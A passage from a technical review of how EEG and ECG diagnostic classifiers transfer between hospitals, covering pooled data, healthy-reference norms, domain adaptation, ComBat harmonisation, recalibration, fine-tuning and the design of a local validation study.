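*Assessing the Impact of Population Data Domain Differences on Transfer Learning*, by Lin, Mo and colleagues, comes closest to a direct test on brain recordings, though it studies EEG-controlled typing rather than diagnosis. It uses a P300 speller, in which a grid of characters flashes on a screen and a classifier looks for the brain's response to the character the user wants. The intended users have amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which gradually takes away muscle control.

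The test users were 11 people with ALS. The researchers trained EEGNet on each user's own data alone, or pretrained it on data from either 18 other people with ALS or 32 people without it, then trained it further on the user's data.

Pretraining on people without ALS worked worse than training on the user's own data. Most users with medium or high accuracy saw it drop sharply, even after further training on their own recordings. Pretraining on people with ALS worked at least as well as personal training. Users with low accuracy mostly benefited from models trained on other people, as expected from the definition of negative transfer when the local baseline is weak.

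The source group's health may not be the cause. The studies of people without ALS used a 9-by-8 grid with flashes every 125 milliseconds, while the ALS studies used a 6-by-6 grid with flashes every 250 milliseconds. EEGNet received the 800 milliseconds of signal after each flash, which include about six later flashes at the faster rate and three at the slower one. Lin and colleagues think the flash interval is more likely than the grid size to influence the signal. Recording people without ALS at the slower rate would separate the effect of the disease from the effect of the task.

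Every user's data contained flashes of both kinds, so the harm here did not come from a link between site and label. External healthy recordings can evidently do harm through a difference in the signal alone. In a diagnostic classifier, this harm would add to that caused by the site-label shortcut.

In *Predicting Cognitive Tasks from Single-Channel EEG through Task-Semantic Alignment*, Kanai (2026) trained a network to recognise which mental task a person was doing. Datasets in which the same people did several tasks seemed useful, but adding datasets with only one or a few tasks sometimes lowered accuracy. Kanai warns that in such data the task can become inseparable from the study's participants and equipment, though the experiments were exploratory and did not isolate that explanation. A healthy-only dataset has a single label, so it could cause the same problem.

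### Larger pools that include patients

Pooling looks better when each outside source has both normal and abnormal recordings. In *Quantity versus Diversity*, Poziomska, Dovgialo and colleagues (2024) compared the Temple recordings with 55,787 EEGs from 39 Polish hospitals, collected by the equipment maker Elmiko. They trained 11 models to separate normal from abnormal recordings. To study the effect of size, they drew smaller samples with the same mix of hospitals. The table gives AUROC in six-fold cross-validation for a random forest, a transformer network and a combination of three models.

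| Data | Recordings | Random forest | Transformer | Combination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temple, one hospital | 2,993 | 0.904 | 0.913 | 0.917 |
| One Polish hospital | 2,993 | 0.828 | 0.851 | 0.865 |
| 39 Polish hospitals | 2,993 | 0.778 | 0.797 | 0.818 |
| 39 Polish hospitals | 11,972 | 0.803 | 0.850 | 0.860 |
| 39 Polish hospitals | 55,787 | 0.817 | 0.875 | 0.887 |

When the datasets were the same size, the models did worst on the data from many hospitals. The Polish recordings also cover more kinds of illness, and epilepsy accounts for 26% of the abnormal ones, compared with about 87% of Temple's. More data made up much of the loss, particularly for the transformer, which overtook the random forest and then widened its lead. Poziomska and colleagues fitted a curve to the scores and estimate that the combination would level off at about 0.91 after several hundred thousand recordings.

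They suggest that very large datasets may compensate for differences between hospitals, but the test recordings came from the same 39 hospitals as the training data. Each training sample had the same mix of hospitals, so the largest had more recordings from each one, about 1,430 on average compared with 77 in the smallest. The gain could therefore come from more data from those hospitals, and the scores do not predict performance at others.

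The test recordings also change from row to row. The single Polish hospital's 0.865 and the full pool's 0.887 were measured on different patients, so we can't tell from them whether that hospital would gain from joining the pool. Poziomska and colleagues could find out by scoring both models on the same held-out patients from that hospital.

Two studies from earlier sections come close to that comparison. In Belloli and colleagues' dementia study, adding the other three centres to the local training data raised the AUROC by only 0.01 on average. Khan and colleagues' network did better on Pakistani recordings when it was trained on Temple data first, though the gain was uncertain. The outside data included patients in both studies, and neither showed clear harm from using it.

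The evidence for ECG is similar. *Deep Neural Networks Generalization and Fine-Tuning for 12-lead ECG Classification* (2023) concludes that large, varied data help networks to generalise, and that continued training on other sources can improve their predictions. Peh and colleagues nevertheless advise hospitals to retrain EEG classifiers on their own recordings and reports if they have them. They found that their three systems, despite different designs, were equally accurate on whole recordings after recalibration on a given dataset. They compared local training with training elsewhere, but not with a combination of the two.

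### Healthy people as a reference

Outside recordings can also define a normal range, as a growth chart does for children's height. Researchers fit a normative model to healthy people only, and then measure how far each patient lies from the value expected at that age:

Z = (patient's value − expected value at that age) ÷ spread at that age

No patients enter the fitting, so the model cannot learn that a particular site means illness.

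The HarMNqEEG project collected recordings from 1,564 healthy people aged 5 to 97, drawn from 14 studies in nine countries and made with 12 different EEG systems. In *Back to the Future of qEEG*, Bosch-Bayard, Guerrero-Sauzameda and colleagues (2026) used these data to build norms for measures such as the theta/beta ratio, which compares slow and fast rhythms. For each measure, they fitted smooth curves showing how the average and spread change with age. The norms cover only people resting with their eyes closed.

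To reduce differences between recorders, Bosch-Bayard and colleagues divided each electrode's spectrum by its average strength between 0.39 and 19.11 Hz. An amplifier that doubles every voltage then has no effect. This step matters for measures that average across electrodes, but not for a ratio of two rhythms at the same electrode, where the doubling cancels anyway. It cannot correct for a filter that weakens some frequencies more than others. Bosch-Bayard and colleagues stopped below 20 Hz partly because filters differ more above that.

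Suppose the expected log theta/beta ratio for healthy 70-year-olds is 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.4. A patient with a value of 1.7 has a Z-score of 2. If a hospital's filter weakens the beta rhythm enough to raise everyone's value by 0.2, everyone's Z-score rises by 0.5. The ranking of patients and controls doesn't change, but the share of healthy people with a Z-score above 2 rises from 2.3% to 6.7%. A few healthy local recordings would reveal the shift.

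Bosch-Bayard and colleagues leave the remaining site differences in the norm, which widens its spread. This makes false alarms rarer but real abnormalities harder to detect. If the standard deviation of the site averages is 0.75 times the standard deviation within a site, the total standard deviation is √(1 + 0.75²) = 1.25 times the within-site value, and a z-score of 2 falls to 1.6. Harmonisation methods such as ComBat try to remove the site differences instead.

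The shortcut returns if researchers train a classifier on Z-scores with patients from the clinic and controls from the norm. The filter in the example would give the two groups different Z-scores even if the patients were healthy. HarMNqEEG also excluded people who took psychoactive drugs, so a patient's deviation from the norm may reflect medication. Bosch-Bayard and colleagues propose using the norms to follow patients through treatment, which they distinguish from classifiers that assign a diagnosis.

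### Norms in depression and dementia

Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built a diagnostic classifier around a healthy reference in *Normative Deviation Modeling for EEG-based Depression Detection*. They trained two generative models on healthy recordings. One compresses a recording into a limited set of learned patterns and rebuilds it, and the other removes noise that was added to it. Both should reproduce recordings unlike the healthy ones less accurately, so the error measures how far a recording deviates from the healthy reference. One version of the classifier, S-NDD, adds a single deviation score to a network's other features. The other, F-NDD, keeps a separate deviation for each of 456 EEG measurements.

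The transfer tests used two public datasets, Mumtaz2016 (34 people with depression and 30 controls) and MODMA (24 people with depression and 29 controls). The table compares the two versions with EEGNet, Deep CORAL (a network that uses correlation alignment), and a nearest-neighbour classifier that copies the labels of similar recordings.

| Model | Mumtaz2016 to MODMA, accuracy | AUROC | MODMA to Mumtaz2016, accuracy | AUROC |
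| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S-NDD | 78.5% | 0.793 | 82.9% | 0.886 |
| F-NDD | 68.2% | 0.701 | 89.1% | 0.942 |
| EEGNet | 50.3% | 0.512 | 79.1% | 0.911 |
| Nearest neighbours | 55.2% | 0.499 | 83.7% | 0.917 |
| Deep CORAL | 57.4% | 0.613 | 76.0% | 0.904 |

The healthy reference seemed to help when moving from Mumtaz2016 to MODMA, where S-NDD had much higher accuracy than the three standard models. But a network trained with artificially generated EEGs had the same AUROC as S-NDD (0.794), so other methods can rank patients above healthy people about as well.

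In the opposite direction, EEGNet and the nearest-neighbour classifier ranked people almost as well as F-NDD, and better than S-NDD. Every model in that test recentred and rescaled its scores using seven groups of healthy recordings from the target. This adjusts all of a model's scores in the same way, so it changes the threshold but not the ranking. The reported figures are consistent with a test on 43 recordings, 28 of them from patients, which would make F-NDD's lead over nearest neighbours about two recordings.

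Jiang and colleagues took the healthy reference from the source dataset's own controls and trained the classifier on that dataset's patients. They did not test whether external healthy recordings improve a model that already has local patients and controls.

*EVA-Net* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates a person's age from the EEG after training on 1,297 people with normal recordings at Qilu Hospital in Shandong, China. In 27 patients with mild cognitive impairment or Alzheimer's disease, the estimated age exceeded the real age by significantly more than in healthy people. The patients came from the same hospital, so this result also doesn't show whether healthy recordings from another hospital would help. Most of the healthy people were between 20 and 59, and dementia patients are usually older, so some of the difference may arise because the network was trained on few people of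 the patients' age.

### The experiment that is missing

No published EEG or ECG study seems to have trained a diagnostic classifier on local patients and controls, with and without outside healthy controls, and compared the two versions on the same local people. Researchers could do this with existing data such as CAUEEG, which has 441 controls and 292 people with dementia from one hospital. They could set aside a fixed test set of patients and controls matched for age, then draw small training sets from the rest to imitate a clinic with few healthy recordings.

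| Training data | What the comparison isolates |
| --- | --- |
| 40 local patients, 10 local controls | The baseline |
| The same, plus 30 outside controls | The effect of outside healthy people |
| The same as the baseline, plus 30 more local controls | The value of 30 controls without a site difference |
| The same as the baseline, plus 30 outside patients and 30 outside controls | Whether outside patients prevent the shortcut |

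All four versions need the same algorithm, number of tuning attempts and class-weighting rule. The researchers should choose each threshold from the local training data and report both the AUROC and the share of healthy local people flagged. Repeating the draw of ten controls many times would show how much the result depends on which ones a clinic happens to have.

The test set has to be large. With 200 patients and 200 controls, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.02. Two classifiers tested on the same people tend to make similar mistakes, so the difference between their AUROCs can be estimated more precisely than if they were tested on different people. If the two AUROC estimates have a correlation of 0.7, the 95% margin for the difference is about ±0.03. CAUEEG could supply roughly 200 patients for testing and still leave enough for repeated draws of 40.

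For ECG, researchers could treat PTB-XL as the local hospital, leave out most of its normal recordings and replace them with normal recordings from Chapman. An easy diagnosis such as atrial fibrillation would be a weak test, since a classifier might learn it well from ten controls. Repeating the experiment with 5, 20 and 80 local controls would show when outside recordings stop helping.

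## Adapting a classifier to the local hospital

A hospital that wants to use a classifier developed elsewhere may be able to give the developers no data, recordings without diagnoses, or recordings with diagnoses. The more it can provide, the more kinds of shift the developers can correct.

### Training for an unknown hospital

When developers have no data from the target, they can only change how they train on the sources. The simplest step is to add source centres, although in Rasmussen and colleagues' Parkinson's study most of the gain came from the second cohort. Domain-generalisation methods try to get more out of the same sources, usually by adding a penalty to the training loss:

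training loss = error on the diagnoses + λ × penalty

The penalty grows when the network depends on differences between sources, and λ sets its strength. Ballas and Diou compared four methods with plain training:

- MMD penalises the maximum mean discrepancy between the network's internal features at different sources.
- CORAL penalises differences in how those features vary and correlate.
- IRM (invariant risk minimisation) looks for features that suit the same final classifier at every source.
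- RSC has no penalty. It switches off the features that currently influence the output most, which forces the network to use others.

They also tested their own network, BioDG, whose final classifier uses features from many layers instead of only the last. For the ECG test, they trained on Chinese and German databases and tested on databases from Georgia and St Petersburg. The table gives F1 averaged over 24 diagnoses. "Home" means held-out recordings from the training databases.

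| Method | Larger network, home | Larger network, new | Smaller network, home | Smaller network, new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain training | 0.311 | 0.195 | 0.242 | 0.146 |
| MMD | 0.285 | 0.203 | 0.169 | 0.108 |
| CORAL | 0.284 | 0.198 | 0.203 | 0.126 |
| RSC | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.221 | 0.074 |
| IRM | 0.068 | 0.046 | 0.068 | 0.046 |
| BioDG | 0.404 | 0.228 | 0.385 | 0.224 |

The paper swaps the two networks' averages. The larger network's scores for individual diagnoses average to the figures printed for the smaller one, so this report's table lists each average under the correct network.

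None of the four methods clearly beat plain training. IRM's training probably failed, because on the held-out recordings from the training databases, its score for each diagnosis was identical on both networks, as it would be if it gave every recording the same few labels. Better tuning might help, since the methods came from computer vision and Ballas and Diou took the settings for each from its original paper. The training data also came from only two groups of sources, which limits what a model can learn from a penalty on differences between sources. BioDG gained 0.03 with the larger network and 0.08 with the smaller one.

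In the EEG test, classifiers had to recognise positive, neutral or negative emotions in recordings of Chinese, French and German people watching film clips. Plain training averaged 73.6% accuracy on people from the training countries and 54.7% on people from the country left out. On the left-out country, the four methods scored between 52.3% and 55.3%, and BioDG scored 59.0%. The test had only 852 ten-second windows and did not involve diagnosis, so it is weak evidence about clinical EEG.

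*HeartBeatAI* reports a much larger gain for ECG. Its network uses MixStyle, which perturbs the statistics of internal features during training to imitate a change of source. When each of four datasets was left out of training in turn, the average F1 rose from 0.32 for a standard network to 0.56. Most of the gain came from Chapman, where F1 rose from 0.16 to 0.87. On the other three datasets, F1 averaged 0.38 for the standard network, 0.45 for a version based on BioDG and 0.46 for the full network. The full network also added layers that weight its channels, so its gains can't be credited to MixStyle alone.

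### Pretraining on other recordings

Pretraining needs no diagnoses, so developers can use far more data than they could label. Lehn-Schiøler, Kjær and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining on Sleep Data Improves non-Sleep Biosignal Tasks*, pretrained a network on 48,093 overnight sleep recordings of brain, heart and breathing signals. They trained it to match the signals recorded from the same person at the same time, then continued its training on labelled EEGs or ECGs. For comparison, they trained the same network from random weights.

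| Test data | Labelled data for further training | Measure | Random weights | Pretrained on sleep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TUAB, normal or abnormal EEG | TUAB | Balanced accuracy | 0.788 | 0.807 |
| Kenyan portable EEG, normal or abnormal | Same dataset | Balanced accuracy | 0.762 | 0.857 |
| CHB-MIT, seizures | CHB-MIT | Balanced accuracy | 0.668 | 0.718 |
| PTB-XL, ECG | CODE, Brazil | F1 | 0.782 | 0.807 |
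| Georgia, ECG | CODE, Brazil | F1 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| CPSC, ECG | CODE, Brazil | F1 | 0.759 | 0.770 |

Only the ECG rows test transfer to a new hospital, and the gains there are 0.01 to 0.03. Of four ordinary networks trained on the Brazilian ECGs without sleep data, the best scored higher than the pretrained network in Georgia (0.763) and on CPSC (0.784), though a different network was best each time. Sleep recordings have only one ECG lead, which may be why they helped less with ECG classification than with EEG. The EEG rows show how much pretraining helps a centre that already has labelled recordings. When the researchers also gave the network the position of each electrode, balanced accuracy on the Kenyan recordings rose to 0.915. They did not report a network with positions but no pretraining, so it is unclear how much of that rise needed the sleep data.

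The choice of pretraining hospitals may matter too. In *PRISM*, Lahiri, Runwal and colleagues (2026) pretrained one network on American and European recordings and an identical one on the same data plus recordings from 9,663 people at South Asian hospitals, then trained both further on labelled data. On five standard tasks with scores for both, the second network's balanced accuracy ranged from 0.030 lower to 0.021 higher than the first's.

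The difference was larger on a new task, telling epilepsy from conditions that resemble it, such as fainting and psychogenic seizures, in EEGs that Indian hospitals recorded between attacks. The mixed network scored 0.607 and the other 0.484. The test set had only ten people per group. A balanced accuracy calculated from 20 people would be a multiple of 0.05, so the scores were probably calculated from segments of recordings, and the uncertainty due to the choice of people is roughly ±0.2. The test recordings also came from the same region as the data added to the mixed pool. If the gain is real, it could be due to the pool's similarity to the target or to its diversity. Several of the researchers work for NeuroDx, an Indian company.

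### Aligning recordings without diagnoses

If a clinic has unlabelled recordings, developers can include them in training and penalise the difference between source and target features. The penalty can be MMD or a difference in covariance. Correlation alignment, which uses covariance, did not fix the schizophrenia classifier.

Aligning features between hospitals can do harm when prevalence differs. Suppose half of the people at the source hospital are ill, compared with 10% at the clinic. If the network's features have the same distribution at both places, any classifier that uses them must flag the same share of people at each. A classifier that is perfect at the source flags 50% of people there, so it also flags 50% at the clinic. At least 40% of the people tested at the clinic get a false alarm, and specificity can't exceed 0.56. Developers can reduce this problem by reweighting the source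 data to match the clinic's prevalence, if they know it.

Adversarial training replaces the fixed measure of distance with a second classifier that tries to identify the site from the features. The network has to produce features that reveal the diagnosis but not the site. Developers usually arrange this with a gradient-reversal layer between the features and the site classifier. The layer passes the features forward unchanged, but when the training signal travels back, it multiplies that signal by −λ. Each weight w in the feature layers then changes as follows:

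change in w ∝ −(g_diagnosis − λ × g_site)

Here the gradients g_diagnosis and g_site are the rates at which the diagnosis and site classifiers' errors rise with w. Suppose they are −0.3 and −0.5, so a higher w helps both classifiers. With λ = 1, the bracket is +0.2 and training lowers w, which loses some diagnostic information to hide the site. With λ = 0.2, the bracket is −0.2 and training raises w. The site classifier's own weights change in the normal direction, so it keeps improving while the features change.

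If every patient comes from one site and every control from another, identifying the site and making the diagnosis are the same task. Training a classifier to ignore the site then also trains it to ignore the diagnosis. CRCC avoids this by using separate site classifiers for patients and controls, but the model can still use site differences to tell the two groups apart.

There is little evidence of what adversarial training alone achieves across hospitals. In their review of earlier work, Ballas and Diou describe an ECG study that used adversarial training on several sources but reported no results between source and target. They also describe an EEG study that treated each person, rather than each hospital, as a domain.

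### Removing only the effect of the equipment

Differences between sites can come from their patients as well as their amplifiers, and adaptation should remove only the amplifiers' effect. Aimoldin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-Gated Provenance Attenuation for Frozen EEG Representations*, separate the two with paired recordings, which capture the same brain activity in two ways. They compute the difference between the network's outputs for each pair and find the few directions that contain these differences. The method changes outputs only in those directions, and only until the estimated probability of the site given the whole output matches the estimate from the unchanged directions alone. It doesn't require diagnoses or retraining the network.

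| Test | Site AUROC before | Site AUROC after | Task AUROC before | Task AUROC after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two EEG references, flicker frequency | 0.683 | 0.510 | 0.753 | 0.753 |
| Two headsets worn together, faces or watches | 0.989 | 0.946 | 0.728 | 0.735 |
| Wet or dry electrodes, flicker frequency | 0.916 | 0.872 | 0.688 | 0.688 |

The correction nearly eliminated the reference effect in a mild test, in which the researchers linked the reference to the task and then shrank the difference between references to 0.5% of its full size. In the same test, LEACE, a standard method that removes linear traces of the site, lowered the task AUROC to 0.656 and barely changed the site AUROC. With real hardware, the site was still easy to identify after correction.

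The correction still made existing classifiers less dependent on the device. One classifier was trained to distinguish faces from watches on data in which the headset was associated with the answer. Its AUROC was 0.914 while the association held and 0.122 at worst when it changed. Correction brought these values to 0.744 and 0.441. A classifier trained without the association scored 0.62, so the correction removed much, but not all, of the shortcut. This test had eight participants and no diagnostic task. A clinic could collect the pairs itself by recording a few volunteers on both its own equipment and the source's, if it can borrow the source's equipment.

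### ComBat

Harmonisation methods adjust the measurements before any classifier sees them. The best known is ComBat, which researchers first used for gene-activity data processed in separate batches. It models each feature, such as the strength of the alpha rhythm at one electrode, as:

y = α + β·x + γ + δ·ε

Here y is a person's measured value, α is the overall average, and β·x is the effect of characteristics x such as age and sex. The site adds a shift γ and multiplies the person's own deviation ε by a scale δ. After estimating these quantities, ComBat removes the site's part and keeps the rest:

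corrected y = α + β·x + (y − α − β·x − γ*) ÷ δ*

Suppose the expected measurement for a person of a given age is 2.0, and the hospital has a shift of 0.3 and a scale of 1.5. A measured value of 2.9 becomes 2.0 + (2.9 − 2.0 − 0.3) ÷ 1.5 = 2.4.

A small site gives poor estimates of its own shift. ComBat therefore shrinks each feature's estimate towards the average shift of all features at that site, on the assumption that one recorder affects many features in similar ways. With the data in units of standard deviations:

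γ* = (n·τ²·γ̂ + δ²·μ) ÷ (n·τ² + δ²)

In this formula, n is the number of people at the site, γ̂ is the feature's raw shift, and μ and τ² are the average and variance of the shifts over all features. If γ̂ is 0.8, μ is 0.2, τ² is 0.1 and δ is 1, the adjusted shift is 0.50 for a site with 10 people and 0.74 for a site with 90, because the larger site's own data get more weight. ComBat shrinks the scale in a similar way.

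Jodoin, Edde and colleagues (2025) tested these assumptions in *ComBAT Harmonization for diffusion MRI*, using brain scans of 441 healthy people. They altered copies of the scans to imitate a second site, so they knew the correct result. ComBat removed shifts and changes of scale well but failed when age had a different effect at the two sites. With fewer than 8 people from the new site, the error was much larger on people left out of the fitting than on those used for it. The error became reasonable with 16 to 32 people and stayed low when their ages spanned at least 40 years. A clinic with ten controls, all in their seventies, would have too few people and too narrow an age range.

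### Why researchers often fit ComBat on controls only

ComBat attributes any difference between sites to equipment unless the covariates x explain it. Suppose a feature averages 0 in controls and 1 in patients, and two clinics use identical equipment. Clinic A's average is 0.8 because 80% of its people are ill, and clinic B's is 0.2 because 20% are. If x omits diagnosis, ComBat fitted on everyone would treat most of this 0.6 difference as a site effect and remove it, which would shrink the gap between A's patients and B's controls from 1 to about 0.4. Fitting ComBat on controls only would avoid this, because their averages are the same at both clinics.

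When Jodoin and colleagues fitted ComBat on 100 healthy people at one site, 52 patients with Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment remained outliers. When they included the patients in the fit, the correction compressed them into the normal range. Adding the diagnosis to ComBat's covariates would preserve the disease effect, but a new patient's diagnosis is unknown because it is what the classifier has to predict.

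This remedy needs controls at every site. If a clinic contributes only patients and another site only controls, ComBat can't separate the effect of the disease from that of the site, for the same reason that regression couldn't in the London and Montreal sleep study. Fitting it to everyone would remove nearly all of the difference between the two groups, including the part due to disease. Fitting it to controls alone would leave it with no data from the clinic, and adding the diagnosis to x wouldn't help. Jodoin and colleagues found a comparable problem when one site had only men and the other only women, where the error was far larger than with balanced groups, even with sex in the model.

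### How harmonisation leaks test data

Researchers often harmonise a whole dataset before cross-validating a classifier, so the correction depends on the test people's own measurements. Serra, Mainas and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of data harmonization of multicentric dataset in ASD/TD classification*, measured the consequences on brain scans of up to 688 people with and without autism. They always fitted the correction on controls, then tested how well a classifier could tell pairs of sites apart. They did this for two selections of people and two kinds of feature.

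| Data used to fit the correction | Median AUROC for identifying the site |
| --- | --- |
| No correction | 0.98–0.99 |
| All controls, including test people | 0.41–0.53 |
| Four fifths of controls, including some test people | 0.47–0.58 |
| Training controls only | 0.63–0.68 |

The autism classifier did best after fitting the correction on all controls, including those in the test set. Fitting it on the training controls alone worked about as well as no correction. The smaller sample doesn't explain the difference, since fitting on a random four fifths of all controls gave nearly the same benefit as fitting on all of them. The improvement in diagnosis therefore came from test data leaking into the correction.

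The leak probably arises because fitting on all controls forces their averages to match across sites, while the averages of patients, who are left out of the fit, need not match. Controls then have an artificial regularity that patients lack, and small differences over thousands of features can add up to a detectable one. Matching averages can also explain site AUROCs below 0.5. If two sites' averages match exactly over training and test people combined, and site A's training people lie slightly above site B's, then A's test people must lie slightly below B's, so the site classifier guesses wrong.

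### ComBat on EEG data

Bott, Zebhauser and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring electroencephalographic chronic pain biomarkers*, applied ComBat to EEG features from 614 people with chronic pain in eight datasets. They estimated the correction only from training data, so ComBat had no shift or scale for a site left out of training. To test on a left-out dataset, they predicted each person's pain several times, each time as if the person had come from a different training site, and averaged the predictions. This gives a prediction but cannot remove the new site's own shift, because the method never estimates it.

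Several studies have compared versions of ComBat by how well they remove site differences. Nugent, Namyst and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-site harmonization for magnetoencephalography spectral power data*, cite an EEG comparison in which a more elaborate version reduced the distance between sites the most and all versions preserved a linear relation with age. Their own study, of magnetic recordings of healthy people from 16 datasets, favoured a version that allows curved relations with age. Neither result shows that ComBat improves diagnosis at a new hospital. The autism study suggests that it may not, although that study used brain scans.

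Jodoin and colleagues propose aligning each site with one fixed, well-populated reference site, which is more practical for a clinic than pooling all sites. The clinic fits its shift and scale once, on its own healthy people, and applies them to every later patient. Adding another hospital doesn't change these values, but the clinic would have to refit them after replacing its amplifier.

### New thresholds and recalibrated probabilities

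If a hospital has labelled local recordings, the simplest way to adapt a classifier is to choose a new threshold, which helps when the classifier still ranks people correctly. A clinic that wants a sensitivity of 0.80 can set the threshold so that 80% of its labelled patients score above it. With 20 patients, the true sensitivity at that threshold would typically differ from 0.80 by about 0.09, and with 50 patients by about 0.06. A clinic with more controls than patients can instead choose a specificity and set the threshold from the controls alone.

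Recalibration corrects the classifier's probabilities. If only prevalence has changed, the clinic can do this without refitting, by multiplying the output odds by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old ones. Suppose half the training data came from patients and the clinic's prevalence is 10%. The odds fall by a factor of nine, so an output of 0.80 becomes 0.31.

If the scores have also become too extreme or too timid, the clinic can fit two numbers, a and b, to its labelled people:

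ln(new odds) = a + b × ln(old odds)

The intercept a raises or lowers all probabilities, and the slope b stretches or compresses them. The ranking and the AUROC stay the same for any positive b. Fitting both takes more data than fitting a alone, and even a is imprecise with 100 labelled people. Its standard error is at least 0.2, so the odds could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. If the clinic over-represented people with the condition in this sample, it also has to correct a for the real prevalence.

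### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues a network's training on labelled local recordings. Unlike alignment or ComBat, it can teach the network a new relation between recordings and diagnoses, including the clinic's labelling rule. The network can also learn shortcuts from the local data, such as signal features specific to a period when staff recorded only patients.

Developers can adjust all of the network's weights or only some. Lahiri and colleagues compared four strategies on the network they had pretrained on mixed sources. The table gives balanced accuracy on three of their six tasks.

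| Weights adjusted | Dementia type | Siena EEGs | Sleep stages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final classifier only | 0.533 | 0.638 | 0.679 |
| Last layer and final classifier | 0.531 | 0.663 | 0.682 |
| Everything at once | 0.545 | 0.738 | 0.673 |
| Final classifier first, then everything | 0.557 | 0.613 | 0.696 |

No strategy was best on every task, and the difference on the Siena recordings was as large as 0.125. A clinic therefore has to use some of its labelled patients to choose a strategy and keep others for the final test.

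Combining source and local data can work better than using either alone. Ho, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models for Epileptogenic Zone Identification in Drug-Resistant Epilepsy*, trained a system to find the tissue that causes seizures, using recordings from electrodes implanted in the brains of 30 patients in Montreal. The second centre, in Brno in the Czech Republic, had much shorter recordings, a different sampling rate and 50 Hz mains instead of 60 Hz. They measured precision, the share of flagged electrode contacts that lay in the tissue surgeons removed or within about 10 millimetres of it.

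| Training data | Mean precision in Brno |
| --- | --- |
| Montreal only | 0.567 |
| Brno only | 0.643 |
| Montreal and Brno | 0.857 |

The researchers could score only the seven Brno patients whose seizures had stopped after surgery, testing on one at a time. The mean precision of 0.857 is six sevenths, which would fit perfect precision in six patients and zero in the seventh. One or two patients could account for most of the gain over Brno data alone, and the 95% interval runs from 0.43 to 1.00. The combined version also used the test patient's own recordings, without labels, during pretraining. This is fair here because doctors have the recordings well before surgery, but it adds up to two days of computing per patient. Within Montreal, the same step raised precision only from 0.927 to 0.938.

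### What a small local test can tell

An adapted classifier still needs to be tested on local people whose data were not used to adapt it. Suppose it flags 40 of 50 patients with the condition, a sensitivity of 0.80. The standard error is √(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 50) = 0.057, so the 95% interval is 0.80 ± 1.96 × 0.057, or about 0.69 to 0.91. The table gives the interval for the same observed sensitivity with other numbers of patients.

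| Patients tested | 95% interval |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.62–0.98 |
| 50 | 0.69–0.91 |
| 100 | 0.72–0.88 |
| 200 | 0.74–0.86 |
| 400 | 0.76–0.84 |

The formula is approximate, and Wilson's more accurate one gives an interval of 0.67 to 0.89 for 50 patients. If the developers reported a sensitivity of 0.90 at their own hospital, a sample of 50 local patients is barely enough to distinguish a real drop from chance. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many patients.

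A small test can detect a collapse in specificity. Peh and colleagues' slowing detector flagged 97% of the recordings without slowing at Lokmanya Tilak Hospital. Testing it on 20 such recordings would have revealed the problem. A classifier with a true specificity of 0.90 will flag six or more of 20 healthy people only about 1% of the time, so a clinic that sees that many false alarms should stop and look for the cause.

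### A local check before use

Before recruiting anyone, a clinic can use about five recordings to check that the software reads the voltage units, sampling rate, reference and channel order correctly, and that the typical signal amplitude is similar to that of the training data. Errors in reading the recordings are easy to fix, but if missed they can be mistaken for a failure of the classifier to transfer.

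Before the main test, the clinic fixes the classifier, its threshold and the lowest acceptable sensitivity and specificity. It then records the people it intends to use the classifier on, ideally everyone referred over a set period. The same staff should record patients and controls on the same machines in the same weeks, in mixed order. The most useful controls are people referred for the same complaint who turn out not to have the disease. Healthy volunteers are easier to tell from patients, so they make specificity look better than it will be in practice.

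Clinicians should diagnose each person by the clinic's usual rule without seeing the classifier's output, which should not affect anyone's care during the test. A second clinician can independently diagnose some of the same people, and how often the two agree gives a rough limit on the accuracy any classifier could show.

At a prevalence of 10%, about 500 consecutive people yield 50 patients and 450 controls. The confidence interval for sensitivity is then wide, but the margin around a specificity of 0.90 is only about ±0.03. A clinic that can't record 500 people can recruit equal numbers of patients and controls over the same weeks, but it then has to use its real prevalence to calculate the share of alarms that are correct.

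If the clinic also needs a new threshold, it can set one on people recorded in the first half of the period and test it on those recorded in the second half. It should also report the AUROC, the results by age group and machine, and the score of a rule that uses only age and sex. Normative models need the same test if doctors will act on their scores. A new amplifier, a software update or a change in who gets referred can make these results invalid, so the clinic should repeat at least the check on 20 healthy people after any of these changes.
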